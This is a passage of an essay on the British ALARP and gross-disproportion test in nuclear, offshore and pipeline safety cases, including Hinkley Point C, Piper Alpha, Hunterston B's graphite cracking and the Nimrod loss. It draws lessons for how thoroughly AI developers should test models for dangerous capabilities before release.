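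This explanation does not fit Locke's scale well either. Experts generally have the least evidence about the rarest accidents, so those accidents should get the largest factor, but Locke's scale gives the smallest factor to low public risks. HSE also already expects analysts to choose figures "on the cautious side". If caution has tripled the estimated probability, a further factor of 3 for uncertainty means the operator may have to spend nine times the benefit it would have calculated from its best estimate. Cost estimates can be too low, which also makes a measure look better value than it is. ONR (2024) accepts that design changes for the reactors at Hinkley Point C took more effort than the designers had estimated.

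Fear of large accidents is closer to the official explanation. In 2006 the government told a House of Lords committee that gross disproportion reflected differences in how people value protection against different kinds of risk. HSE had earlier suggested adjusting the price of lost lives for society's "known extra aversion" to accidents that kill many people at once. Some early proposals went further and used formulas in which the weight on an accident grew faster than the number of deaths. According to Radov and colleagues, these proposals drew wide criticism, and neither HSE nor ONR now uses such a formula. An analyst who has already raised the loss to allow for this fear would count it twice by also allowing for it in the disproportion factor.

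Fear is also hard to separate from other harm. HSE thought that people react more strongly to one large accident than to the same number of deaths in separate accidents partly because large accidents cause other damage. The Chernobyl disaster, for example, also disrupted the surrounding area, reduced electricity production and frightened people in other countries. An analyst who includes those losses in the accident's cost has already counted part of what people fear.

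The remaining explanation is that money values leave out some harms. A major accident could change a country's energy policy or end its nuclear industry, and the standard British assessment of accident costs did not cover such effects. Radov and colleagues think these effects should be allowed for, but consider a multiplier an arbitrary way to do it. They would have officials list the effects without a money value alongside the others, and then use judgement.

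They also quote Andrew Evans, a transport safety expert, who thinks the word "gross" made sense in 1949 because the law then put so little value on a life. The widow in Edwards received £984, equal to about £27,000 in 2009. By then the official value of preventing a fatality was £1.59 million, about 60 times as much. Evans argues that officials have since corrected the low values that "gross" made up for, so applying a multiplier today corrects them twice. He is persuasive about deaths and injuries, though he has to assume the judges were thinking of compensation payments. His comparison does not show how much to allow for an evacuated town or a lost industry.

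Suppose an inspector reaches a factor of 10 by multiplying 2 for uncertain estimates, 2 for public fear and 2.5 for harm the calculation may leave out. If the operator has already used a cautious probability and included that harm, only the 2 for fear should remain. If the operator and regulator never say what the factor is for, they can't make this adjustment, and they may argue about the number without noticing that they disagree about the reasons.

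Correcting the estimates and using no factor would be clearer in principle, but the company usually makes the estimates, and it saves money if they are low. A fixed factor gives some protection against this, provided the company cannot argue it down one item at a time. For an AI developer, which runs the tests, keeps the records and pays for any further search, this seems a stronger reason for a multiplier than any of the four explanations. It would no longer apply if someone independent made the estimates.

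### What the company may count as a cost

The ratio also depends on what the company may include in its sacrifice. ONR allows the costs the company bears in carrying out the measure, such as buying and installing equipment and training staff. It also allows lost profit, for example when a power station has to shut down while engineers fit a new valve. If the station was going to shut down anyway and the work adds three days, the operator may include only the profit it loses in those three days.

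ONR does not count inability to pay, although it will sometimes treat practical difficulties in prioritising the work as part of the "time" or "trouble" involved. A site also cannot include costs that fall on a neighbouring site unless the same company owns both. ONR does not believe it has the authority to weigh wider national interests such as cutting carbon emissions or "keeping the lights on".

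ONR usually expects the benefit of a safety measure to include avoided harm outside the site, including clean-up and other social and economic damage as well as deaths and injuries. It is less clear whether to count the operator's own losses in an accident. HSE says that savings from a measure should reduce its cost, and those savings might include the value of a reactor that the measure saves. But when EDF and AREVA, the French companies behind the reactors at Hinkley Point C, calculated the cost of an accident, they left out the lost reactor and its lost revenue, citing the nuclear inspectors' own technical guide. Leaving out that revenue makes the comparison lopsided, because profit lost during a safety shutdown still counts against a measure.

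Under these rules, an AI developer that delayed a model for testing could not count the loss to patients or businesses that had to wait for it, since that loss falls outside the company. If the delay would cause deaths, the developer could reasonably object that the gross disproportion test ignored them. A government that adopted ALARP for capability testing would have to decide whether someone other than the safety regulator should weigh that loss.

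### Refusing measures at Hinkley Point C

Hinkley Point C uses a version of a French design called the EPR. EDF and AREVA had not formally applied ALARP while designing it, so when British regulators assessed the design they had to go back and ask whether they had missed any reasonable improvement. They chose seven options, taken from changes that foreign regulators had required, features of Sizewell B and weaknesses that came to light during the British assessment. In EDF and AREVA's *Review of possible design modifications to confirm design meets ALARP principle* (2012), the formula for the value of a modification is:

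**value = A × C × ΔF × T**

A is the cost of the accident, C adjusts for discounting, ΔF is the reduction in the accident's yearly frequency, and T is the reactor's 60-year design life. Where they could, the companies compared this value with the cost of the modification. They also used engineering arguments, and for some options they relied mainly on these.

| Option | Where the idea came from | Main published argument |
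|---|---|---|
| A third line for injecting boron, which slows the nuclear reaction | Sizewell B has four lines; Finland wanted a spare pump | Withheld as confidential |
| A filtered vent to release pressure from the reactor building | Finland | The building's cooling system can already discharge heat by two separate routes |
| Larger tanks of emergency cooling water | Finland | A complete break of a main coolant pipe is extremely unlikely |
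| Moving a weld away from the middle of the reactor vessel | Sizewell B | The weld is well shielded, and moving it would create other problems |
| Greased steel cables in the concrete building instead of cemented ones | Earlier British reactors | The cemented cables will be reliable enough |
| Changing the main coolant pipes and their inspection | The British assessment | Inspectors could not examine some welds properly |
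| Higher-pressure emergency water pumps | Sizewell B | They would help in some accidents and make others worse |

EDF and AREVA rejected every option except the changes to the coolant pipes and their inspection. They removed the accident costs and the values of the options from the published version as commercially confidential, so outsiders cannot check the ratios. This is a serious weakness because the test depends on them. AI developers would have similar reasons for keeping their figures secret.

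A few technical figures survive, and they show how little the multiplier can matter. For the weld, the companies estimated a 1 in 100 million chance per year that the reactor vessel would fail catastrophically. If such a failure did £10 billion of harm, as in the earlier example, eliminating the risk for 60 years would be worth £6,000. Even with a factor of 10, the operator would not have to spend more than £60,000, which is far too little to redesign a reactor vessel. If the harm were £1 trillion, the limit at the same factor would be £6 million.

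The decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether the 1 in 100 million figure is right. EDF and AREVA had some physical evidence about the weld. A heavy steel reflector around the core shields the weld, so over 60 years it would receive less than a fifth of the neutron exposure that an older French design receives in 40. The older designs had shown no significant damage. An AI developer that claimed a similarly tiny chance of a missed capability would also escape nearly every further test, whatever the disproportion factor.

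ONR has accepted this kind of reasoning when it trusted the figures. In another reactor design, the ABWR, operators would have to lower heavy casks of used fuel 21 metres to get them out of the building. A dropped cask could release a lot of radioactivity and might kill people, but the estimated chance was 1 in 100 million per operation. ONR's inspectors agreed that further engineering would probably be grossly disproportionate, but still required the designers to show that the likelihood was low.

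The filtered vent was harder to reject. It lets steam out of the reactor building in a controlled way after the fuel has melted, before the pressure bursts the building. EDF and AREVA relied instead on a system that sprays water inside to cool it, and pointed out that an American assessment had found the vent not worth its cost. But at the end of the design assessment, ONR asked for another look at ways of limiting the pressure. The spray needed electricity, and the cause of the accident might also have cut off all power. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan, operators around the world were adding vents to existing reactors. Radov and colleagues report that the dispute was eventually resolved satisfactorily, but that the process was costly because there was no good way to settle such a technical disagreement.

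A disproportion factor could not have settled it. The factor can correct a probability that is too low by some multiple, but if the analyst has left out an event that disables several protections at once, the calculation treats its probability as zero, and no factor can change that. Similarly, if a developer never considers that a model might become dangerous when connected to a particular tool, a larger factor will not lead the developer to test that combination.

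The one option that EDF and AREVA accepted concerned inspection for defects. They wanted to treat a complete break of a main coolant pipe as so unlikely that the reactor need not be designed for it. To claim this, they needed high confidence that no serious defect would develop in the pipes, which required thorough inspection. In the design first proposed, the straight ends of some pipe sections were too short for inspectors to aim ultrasound at the welds from the best angle. Bending the pipes could also leave surface ripples that might make ultrasound less effective in places.

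The companies concluded that they could not keep their claim if they left the pipes and the inspection plan as they were. They could have dropped the claim and fitted restraints to hold a broken pipe in place, but they judged that the restraints would do more harm than good to safety. So they changed the shape of the pipes and added further ultrasonic methods, neither of which had any significant drawback that they could identify. They decided this by engineering judgement, with no published ratio of cost to benefit.

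So the quality of inspection had to match the strength of the claim that depended on it. The refusal of larger water tanks relied on the same claim, since EDF and AREVA attributed the low chance of a pipe break partly to their inspection standards. An AI developer makes a comparable claim when it releases a model without extra safeguards because its tests found no dangerous ability. To support that claim, it would need to search more thoroughly than if it assumed the ability was there and applied the safeguards. The stronger claim at Hinkley Point C required, among other things, a short length of straight pipe in the coolant circuit, which reduced the number of welds that inspectors could not fully examine. ONR understands that future EPRs will also have this straight pipe.

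## Piper Alpha: the test in offshore oil and gas

Offshore oil and gas companies also make their ALARP arguments in safety cases, because of a disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, in July 1988. Hydrocarbon leaked, turned to vapour, mixed with the air and ignited. The accident killed 165 workers and two rescuers. *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* (Pape, 1992) called it the world's worst offshore accident.

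Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. According to HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* (2006), his central recommendation was that the operator or owner of every offshore installation should have to write a safety case and submit it to HSE for acceptance. HSE also took over responsibility for offshore safety. *Proposed Offshore Safety Cases* (Mansfield, 1992) described the change as a move from prescriptive rules to goal-setting ones. For example, instead of having to fit a set number of fire pumps, an operator would have to control the risk of fire and explain why its pumps are enough.

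Prescriptive rules are easy to check, but they cover only the dangers their drafters expected. This would be a serious weakness in AI, where a list of required tests could be out of date within months and a developer could pass every test without looking for anything else. Goal-setting rules avoid that problem by giving the company more freedom, but the company can also use that freedom to choose a convenient argument.

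### What the operator must show

The 2015 regulations now cover what the law calls external waters, and the 2005 regulations cover internal waters such as estuaries and sea lochs. Under both, the operator must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks, and taken or planned measures to control them. It must also show that its management system is adequate and that it has arrangements for auditing that system.

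In the 2015 definition, which HSE reproduces in its criteria for choosing what to investigate, a major accident includes a fire, explosion, loss of well control or release of a dangerous substance. The event must cause death or serious injury, or have "a significant potential" to do so. A large gas leak can therefore count even if it never ignites. An AI law with a similar definition would make developers account for near misses, such as a model completing most of a harmful task before a safeguard stopped it.

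According to HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, acceptance of a safety case is a professional judgement and "does not mean that the installation is safe". HSE looks for a reasoned argument that contains the required information and shows no obvious breach of the law on major accidents. It can still accept a case that shows an obvious breach if the case includes a plan to fix it. An AI regulator could likewise accept a gap in testing before release if there was a plan to close it, but a promise to test later would be worth much less after release.

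### The price of averting a death offshore

The minimum usually reported for offshore work is about £6 million for each death averted. HSE's value of preventing a fatality was about £1 million in 2001, which would imply a disproportion factor of 6. The £6 million figure is unconfirmed and may be out of date. According to HSE's *Safety cases*, the regulator has withdrawn GASCET, its guidance for assessing the parts of a safety case that deal with major accidents, and is moving whatever remains relevant into new guides.

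A factor of 6 is twice the highest figure Locke gave the Sizewell B inquiry for workers. One good reason for the difference is that offshore workers live beside the plant and cannot easily leave, so one fire can kill many of them. HSE gives more weight to accidents of that kind. It also accepts that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

To see what the higher factor would do, suppose a platform has 20 years left to run, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that would kill 20 people. A water-spray system costing £1.5 million would cut that chance to 1 in 5,000. The number of deaths it would avert is:

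**20 deaths × (1/1,000 − 1/5,000) × 20 years = 0.32**

Each death averted would cost £1.5 million ÷ 0.32, or about £4.7 million. The table compares this with three possible limits. The last uses £2.5 million as the value of preventing a fatality, the figure pipeline operators adopted for 2025.

| Limit for each death averted | Most the operator must spend | Result |
|---|---|---|
| £3 million (3 × £1 million) | £960,000 | It may refuse the system |
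| £6 million (6 × £1 million) | £1.92 million | It must install the system |
| £15 million (6 × £2.5 million) | £4.8 million | It must install the system |

A limit fixed in pounds weakens as prices rise. If HSE had left the offshore minimum at £6 million, it would now be 2.4 times the pipeline operators' value, which is below Locke's top figure for nuclear workers. Elicitation could have the opposite problem because computing tends to get cheaper. A round of tests that was grossly disproportionate last year might be compulsory this year, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison even if its estimate of the danger hadn't changed.

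### How inspectors reach a decision

HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* sets out how inspectors of major-hazard sites should apply the test. HID was HSE's Hazardous Installations Directorate. Inspectors start with relevant good practice, which is the minimum standard. If the risk is still too high, the company must consider every further option and adopt all the reasonably practicable ones. It can't choose a much cheaper option that protects people less when the better one is also reasonably practicable.

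A calculation cannot excuse a company from following good practice, as Andy Rushton, a specialist inspector in the directorate, reminded pipeline operators in *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis* (2006). However, HID recognised that for some of the hazards that safety cases cover, good practice may not exist or may not go far enough. For example, much of the guidance for onshore sites does not deal adequately with risks to the public. Elicitation is in a similar position because its methods are new and still changing, so an AI developer would have to rely on the calculation much sooner than an oil company does.

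HID divides the cost of averting one death by the official value of preventing a fatality. It expects the limit on this ratio to be at least 1, and possibly at least 2, where a risk is close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary with intolerable risk. Between those points, the assessment team decides the limit together. These figures assume cautious estimates of risk and realistic costs, so a company can't make a measure look too expensive by pricing a more elaborate version than it needs.

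The inspectors consider the risk to the most exposed individual separately from the risk of killing many people. If either risk makes a measure reasonably practicable, the company must take it. Under the same rule, an AI developer could not skip a test because the risk to each person is tiny if the possible number of deaths would justify the test.

HID also applies the precautionary principle when two conditions hold. First, there must be good reason to believe that serious harm could occur, based on either evidence or a plausible account of how it would happen. Second, the science must be too uncertain for anyone to confidently rule out a measure using cost-benefit analysis. The company should then adopt measures that are reasonable on their face.

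Many decisions about elicitation would meet both conditions, but the rule is much less useful for deciding when to stop. HID treats a risk as ALARP when neither the inspectors nor the operator can think of another measure that looks reasonable. People examining a platform may well reach that point, but people testing a model rarely would. The developer and regulator would still have to agree on when a further attempt stops looking reasonable.

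### Pipeline operators and the factor of 30

The factors for major hazards on land have the same origin as the nuclear ones. An HSE draft from July 2004, in the papers of the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA, 2004), gives the Sizewell figures and records that HID used "similar rules of thumb".

Rushton gave a much higher number in his talk to the association in May 2006. On one slide he told operators to select a disproportion factor and added "rarely >~30". He did not explain how he arrived at the number, and HID's written guidance has no upper limit. The highest likely factor in HSE's checklist is about 10. The 30 is therefore best read as one inspector's idea of the extreme, and a company could not rely on it as an official ceiling.

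In Rushton's example, a plant has 20 years left to run and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill two people. Eliminating that risk would avert an expected 0.004 deaths. At £1.3 million per death, the benefit is about £5,000, so a disproportion factor of 10 gives a spending limit of about £50,000. A factor of 30 would raise the limit to only about £150,000.

He also described how BP had made these decisions. Under a policy published in 1994 and later revised, BP considered a measure worthwhile if it cost less than $1 million for each life saved. Above $10 million, it did not, except in extraordinary circumstances. Subsea isolation valves, which can shut off a pipeline on the seabed before its contents feed a fire on the platform, had an estimated cost of £80 million for each life saved. This is more than 60 times Rushton's value for a life, so even a disproportion factor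 of 30 would not have required them. The prices come from different years, but the difference is too large for that to change the result. Anyone arguing for the valves would have had to challenge BP's estimate of the risk.

The association's current guide, UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), recommends a factor of 10 unless a member company already has its own. It illustrates the method with invented figures for two pipelines. Slabbing means laying protective slabs over the pipe.

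| Pipeline | Measure | Cost per year | Cost ÷ benefit | Result at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban | Extra patrols | £2,700 | 4.1 | Not grossly disproportionate |
| Suburban | 100 metres of slabbing | £3,125 | 3.4 | Not grossly disproportionate |
| Rural | 300 metres of slabbing | £9,375 | 10.1 | Borderline |
| Rural | 300 metres of thicker pipe | £25,000 | 24.9 | Grossly disproportionate |

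UKOPA tells an operator with this borderline result to check that all its assumptions are adequate and cautious. If they are, the operator may decide against the slabs. This is sensible, because nobody can estimate the risk of a pipeline accident precisely enough to distinguish 10.1 from 10.

In the rural example, the answer also depends on what the thicker pipe is compared with. The ratio of 24.9 comes from comparing it with doing nothing. Slabbing would already remove most of the risk, and choosing the thicker pipe instead would prevent only about 0.00003 more casualties a year for an extra £15,625. That extra cost is nearly 200 times the extra benefit.

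HID asks companies to measure every option against the same starting point. This works well for choosing between alternatives but would be misleading for successive rounds of elicitation. A developer that compared ten rounds of testing with no testing could make the tenth round look worthwhile because the first three found so much.

Ireland has chosen a firmer rule. The *ALARP Demonstration Guidance Document* from CER, the energy regulator, defines gross disproportion as a multiple of a set price for averting a death. In the current version, which UKOPA summarises, that price is at least €3.1 million and the multiple must be at least 2. A company needs a robust justification to use a multiple below 10. Without one, it must be prepared to spend at least €31 million for each death averted. An AI regulator could do the same, giving developers a definite number from the start and leaving them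 to argue for a lower one.

### Did safety cases prevent accidents?

HSE assessed about 250 offshore safety cases in two years (Brighton, Feamley and Brearley, 1995, *HSE Assessment of Explosion Risk Analysis in Offshore Safety Cases*). In its own evaluation of the regulations, HSE found "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk". It also found that companies were directing their safety spending better, managers generally supported the approach, and workers felt more confident. HSE cited independent research in support, but it was judging a system it ran. The workers' confidence is also weak evidence, because people can feel safer even when the risk hasn't fallen.

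Complying with the regime had cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, at the lower end of HSE's forecast. At £6 million for each death averted, spending £1.3 billion would be justified on lives alone if it averted about 217 deaths, more than Piper Alpha caused. At £1 million, it would have to avert 1,300. This comparison understates the regime's benefits, which continued after 1995 and included preventing the loss of platforms. Even so, the case for the regime depends heavily on how likely another disaster was.

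The later record is good. The industry's trade body, OGUK, reported no work-related deaths in 2020 for the fifth year running. Its *Health & Safety Report 2021* (2021) shows that reportable incidents fell by 30% that year to 204. The pandemic may explain part of that fall, but the injury rate, which adjusts for the size of the workforce, also fell by 20%. These figures mostly reflect everyday accidents, and a platform can have few injuries for years and still be at risk of a leak that causes an explosion.

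No accident on a British offshore installation since Piper Alpha in 1988 has killed as many people, but this too could be luck. Suppose that under the old rules such a disaster would have happened once every 25 years on average. Even if the reforms had achieved nothing, there would be about a 22% chance of going 38 years without another. The industry's equipment and regulator also changed after Piper Alpha, so it is hard to say how much of any improvement came from safety cases. They probably helped, but we can't prove it from the accident record.

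Rushton was doubtful about the calculations in particular. He thought cost-benefit analysis supported perhaps one in ten plausible proposals for reducing risk at major-hazard sites. When he asked whether it had reduced risk, he answered "some limited improvement", followed by a question mark. He suggested that it might be more valuable for helping people communicate about risk.

The main objection to safety cases is that they become paperwork. A company can hire consultants to write a long document that satisfies the regulator but that nobody on the platform uses. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. Defenders reply that writing the case makes a company look for hazards it might otherwise miss, and that inspectors can check whether the platform matches the document. HSE seems to have accepted part of the objection, since one aim of the 2005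 regulations was to move staff from assessing safety cases to inspection and verification. An AI regulator could do similar checks by having its own testers repeat some of the elicitation on a model whose developer had found nothing dangerous.

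## Hunterston B and Nimrod: two disputes over how hard to look for a fault

A spray system or a thicker pipe reduces a risk that the company already knows about. Two British disputes concerned the earlier step of finding the risk. At Hunterston B, a nuclear power station on the west coast of Scotland, EDF and ONR had to settle how much of an ageing reactor to inspect and how long it could run before the next inspection. Engineers assessing hazards on the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, stopped before they had finished, and the aircraft kept flying. These are probably the closest British precedents for elicitation, because in both cases the safety measure in question was to search further for faults.

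### Why the graphite cracks

Hunterston B had two reactors, Reactor 3 and Reactor 4. Both were advanced gas-cooled reactors, a type that only Britain uses. According to ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020), each core contains about 3,000 graphite bricks, each 825 millimetres high and 460 across. Keys connect the bricks by fitting into slots called keyways. The stacked bricks form vertical channels. Some channels hold the fuel, and control rods drop into others to shut the reactor down.

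Radiation shrinks the graphite over the years, and the resulting stress concentrates at the keyways, where the bricks eventually crack. Engineers had long expected this cracking late in the reactors' lives. A brick with one narrow crack behaves much like a sound one. But if many bricks crack and the cracks open, the channels can bend, and a control rod or a fuel assembly might get stuck. EDF therefore had to show that the rods would still go in after an earthquake so strong that it is expected only once in 10,000 years. It could not replace the bricks, so if it failed to show this, it would have to keep the reactor shut.

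Inspectors look for cracks from inside the fuel channels, which they can do only while the reactor is shut down. Each core has 308 channels, and EDF normally inspected about 10% of them. Inspecting every channel would mean a much longer shutdown, and the results would start to go out of date once the reactor restarted. Instead, EDF used a computer model called CrackSim to estimate the condition of the whole core from the sample.

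A 10% sample can give a fair estimate of how common a defect is, but it can easily miss a rare one. The table shows the chance of missing a defect altogether if inspectors choose the channels at random.

| Channels with the defect | Chance of missing it with 31 channels | Chance of missing it with 86 channels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 72% |
| 3 | 73% | 37% |
| 10 | 34% | 4% |

EDF chose most of the channels in a routine inspection to represent the core, and chose the rest because it expected to find damage in them.

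### What the 2018 inspections found

Before inspecting Reactor 3 in March 2018, EDF told ONR what it expected to find and what it would do about each possible result. ONR's *Return to service safety case for Reactor 4 following core inspection results* (2019) describes three outcomes. If the findings matched expectations (Route A), the reactor could run until September. If they were broadly as expected (Route B), that period might be shortened. Under Route C, which included finding more than 13 newly cracked bricks, EDF would need a new safety case before restarting the reactor.

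EDF planned to inspect 26 channels and added two more after seeing the early results. It found 25 newly cracked bricks. Fourteen had cracked at their own keyways, while cracks opening in neighbouring bricks had split the other 11. EDF's predictions had left out this second process, which engineers call induced cracking.

EDF said in its *Hunterston B Update* (May 2018) that cracks were appearing slightly faster than it had modelled. It said Reactor 3 could return to operation but would stay shut while EDF worked on the longer-term safety case. ONR's graphite inspector described the number of cracked bricks as "considerably outside" what EDF had expected in the representative channels. EDF had committed itself to the figure of 13 before looking, so 25 cracked bricks meant a new safety case under either description. Without that figure, the two sides could have argued for months about which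 description was fairer.

That summer EDF inspected 38 more channels, this time close to known cracks, and found 70 cracked bricks in 26 of them. The higher rate raised the possibility that bricks were still cracking while the reactor was idle, so EDF re-inspected 17 channels. Most had not changed, but one brick that had been sound in March now had a crack from top to bottom, and a partial crack in another had grown to full height.

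By then EDF had inspected 86 channels, or 28% of the total. Two ONR officials, Harrison and Fannin (2019), estimated in *Update on Hunterston B* that the whole core had 377 cracked bricks, more than the 350 allowed by EDF's safety case. They concluded that the reactor had probably been running outside this allowance, which they considered cautious. EDF had calculated that the core would still work safely with 700 cracked bricks, so the excess had used up only part of the safety margin.

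EDF shut Reactor 4 in October 2018 and inspected 34 channels. It found 36 cracked bricks and estimated from them that the core contained about 209. To be 99.9% confident of not underestimating, it used figures of 319 for Reactor 4 and 505 for Reactor 3. That confidence level applies only to the kinds of cracking included in the model, and until 2018 the model had not fully allowed for induced cracking.

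### The terms for restarting

Reactor 4 stayed shut for about 10 months and Reactor 3 for about 29. ONR then allowed both to run again, but only for short periods.

| Reactor | ONR's permission | Length of run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | August 2019 | About 4 months |
| 3 | August 2020 | About 6 months |
| 4 | September 2020 | About 6 months |
| Both | April 2021 | About 6 months each |

ONR set each limit in terawatt-days, a measure of how much energy the core had produced. This unit makes sense because irradiation ages the graphite, and it meant that EDF could not gain extra output by running the reactor harder. When Reactor 4 performed well after its first restart, EDF (2019) announced that the reactor would reach its permitted output in December and come offline for another inspection. Any extension would have needed ONR's agreement. According to ONR's *Agreement to EC 367341* (2020), ONR barred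 EDF from restarting the reactor for the September 2020 run until ONR had assessed the new safety case.

The four-month limit for Reactor 4 came from comparing the two reactors. Reactor 3 was about nine months ahead in ageing, and EDF had inspected more than a quarter of its channels. If Reactor 4 ran for only four months, its core would still be younger than Reactor 3's had been at shutdown, so EDF would be operating it within a range of ageing that inspectors had already seen.

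The comparison had one gap, because Reactor 4 contained about 30 bricks that shrank more than usual and tended to crack early, and Reactor 3 had none. EDF deliberately inspected some of these bricks. ONR's inspector considered this an efficient way to see the most advanced damage, which EDF could find in Reactor 3 only by inspecting many more channels.

ONR accepted the small sample from Reactor 4 largely because of the large one from Reactor 3. The inspector wrote that examining three times the normal number of channels in Reactor 3 had brought "significant safety benefit", and noted that some of EDF's earlier predictions had been inaccurate when there was no older reactor to compare with. The sample size needed therefore depended on whether an older reactor had already been examined, and the thirty-four channels that were enough for Reactor 4 might not have been enough for Reactor 3.

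This left a problem with Reactor 3, because no other reactor of its type had so many cracked bricks. ONR asked for stronger evidence than it had accepted for Reactor 4. After a new inspection of Reactor 4 in January 2020, ONR had EDF revise its predictions and compared them with those of ONR's own advisers. The revised figures, calculated at 99.9% confidence, are below. The last column gives the level of damage at which EDF had shown the core would still function.

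| Condition of the bricks | Predicted after 6 months | Predicted after 12 months | Level shown to be tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cracked bricks | 781 | 943 | 1,331 |
| One crack, open 6–12 mm | 109 | 224 | 831 |
| One crack, open more than 12 mm | 22 | 28 | 200 |
| Two or more cracks | 49 | 68 | 300 |

According to these predictions, the core would have stayed within its limits for a year, but EDF asked to run it for only six months. The shorter interval gave some protection if the predictions were wrong, and parts of them rested on little evidence. When ONR assessed Reactor 4 in 2019, the data on how fast cracks widen came from only about ten cracks, because EDF had to measure the same crack at two inspections to calculate its rate.

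### Moving the limit

In the 2019 safety case for Reactor 4, EDF doubled the first limit of 350 cracked bricks to 700 and raised the tolerable level from 700 to 1,331. In the 2020 case for Reactor 3, it removed the lower limit. If EDF had kept that limit at 700, the prediction of 781 would have exceeded it.

This understandably looked suspicious, because a limit does little to constrain a company that can raise it whenever it gets close. ONR replied that removing the lower limit did not weaken the case, because EDF still had to show a substantial margin below the higher one. ONR also considered the total a poor guide to danger, since most of the cracks were narrow. Wide cracks and bricks with several cracks mattered more, and the margins for those were larger.

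EDF also had to do new analysis to justify the higher figures, and some of it weakened its case. EDF first lowered its estimate of how much an earthquake would shake the core, after finding that its old model wrongly tied the reactor vessel to the surrounding building. It later found that it had not properly allowed for the building's rocking motion, and that some of the keys between the bricks could be up to 45% weaker than it had thought. To account for this, EDF assumed that an earthquake might leave another 100 bricks with two or more cracks, which would bring the total to about 150, half the tolerable level.

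ONR's inspector accepted this but thought the method was approaching "its limit of viability". For any longer run, the inspector wanted EDF to identify the main uncertainties and work out their combined effect. So EDF could not have kept raising the limit indefinitely by the same method, although it still proposed each new figure.

Inspection results after the first limited runs at Hunterston B and its sister station, Hinkley Point B, matched the revised predictions. This supports ONR's decision, but a few months of operation at each reactor was not a very severe test of the predictions. ONR described Hunterston B's 2021 runs as its last. EDF has since removed the fuel, and ONR (2025) has found the safety case for the next stage adequate.

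### Whether ONR weighed the search in ALARP terms

One of the two main claims in EDF's 2019 safety case for Reactor 4 was that the company had taken all reasonably practicable measures. EDF included the inspections under this claim and argued that 34 channels were statistically more than enough to estimate the condition of the core.

EDF also considered keeping the reactor shut while it gathered more evidence. Inspectors had seen bricks that might soon split into three or more pieces, and EDF could have waited for further work, such as tests on a rig, to check its predictions of how such bricks would behave. It applied the gross disproportion test to gathering this evidence, and judged that waiting would be grossly disproportionate to the increase in nuclear risk. The sacrifice was several months of lost electricity sales, which ONR allows a company to count. ONR's account of the argument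 gives no figure for either the lost sales or the risk.

Some invented figures show what the test would require here. Suppose that waiting would cost EDF £50 million, a serious accident would do £10 billion of harm and the disproportion factor is 10. EDF would have to wait only if the extra evidence could be expected to reduce the chance of an accident during the run by at least:

**£50 million ÷ (10 × £10 billion) = 1 in 2,000**

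That is an enormous reduction for a nuclear reactor. If the evidence would lower the chance by 1 in 10,000, the test would require EDF to sacrifice at most £10 million. With costs on this scale, it would permit a restart even when the risk was far too high for ONR to accept. The test could not have protected the public by itself, and the limits on cracking and running time mattered much more.

The published assessment of the graphite does not record whether ONR agreed that waiting would be grossly disproportionate. In the short passage on ALARP, the inspector wrote that the strength of EDF's position lay in a set of 12 flexible control rods, which could enter a bent channel and shut down the reactor without the other rods, and a system for injecting nitrogen to keep it shut down. Both reduce the harm from undetected cracks, so they make a less thorough search easier to defend.

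ONR asked whether the inspections gave enough confidence in the condition of the core at the end of four months. It did not compare the cost of inspecting a 35th channel with what that channel might reveal. It also could not rely on relevant good practice, because little or none existed for reactors of this type and age. ONR therefore judged the inspections against the claim EDF wanted to base on them, much as EDF and AREVA had matched their pipe inspections to their claim at Hinkley Point C.

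ONR came closer to ALARP when it considered debris. Cracking bricks can shed small pieces of graphite, which might block the gas that cools the fuel. ONR's *Fault Studies Assessment of the Hunterston B R4 Return to Service Safety* (2019) found "significant uncertainty" about how large a blockage would melt the fuel's metal casing. ONR challenged EDF on whether it could reduce the risk further, then accepted the risk for four months. For later safety cases, ONR told EDF to find out at what point melting would begin.

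Two independent studies commissioned by EDF indicated that blocking about 17% of the flow would not melt the casing, and that blocking about 24% would be only slightly worse. In 2020 ONR concluded that EDF had taken "all reasonably practicable steps to reduce the uncertainties" in the time available. ONR kept the issue open so that it could discuss with EDF what further work might become practicable.

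Here ONR applied the ALARP standard directly to a gap in knowledge, although it still didn't estimate what closing the gap would cost. How much EDF had to learn depended partly on how much time it had already had. ONR accepted an open question for a four-month run in 2019, but EDF had to do more work on it before the next run. A developer might similarly release a model briefly to a few users with some questions open, and have to answer them before releasing it more widely.

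ONR also acted without complete evidence about the debris. Nobody could say how likely a serious blockage was, so the graphite inspector recommended treating it as something that might happen once in 10,000 years of operation, which was frequent enough that EDF had to address it in the reactor's safety analysis. Assuming that a hazard exists and protecting against it can substitute for a longer search.

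### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that escaped fuel had most probably touched a very hot air duct and ignited.

The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the aircraft, compiled between 2001 and 2005, that should have dealt with this danger. BAE Systems, the aerospace company responsible for the design, carried out the first two phases, which were supposed to identify and assess the hazards. The ministry's own Nimrod project team handled the rest, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

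When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", with some in both groups. For many of these hazards, BAE had written only a vague recommendation for further work. The hazard of a fire at the hot air duct was both open and unclassified.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE's representatives gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that the task was complete, and deliberately did not tell them how much was unfinished. The customer could still have found out from BAE's reports, which included the open hazards. But the project team had not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading any of them.

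The project team then had to classify the outstanding hazards itself. It classed the fire hazard as "tolerable", which Haddon-Cave thought was plainly wrong. So the Nimrods kept flying under a safety case in which nobody had properly assessed the risk of the fire that later destroyed XV230.

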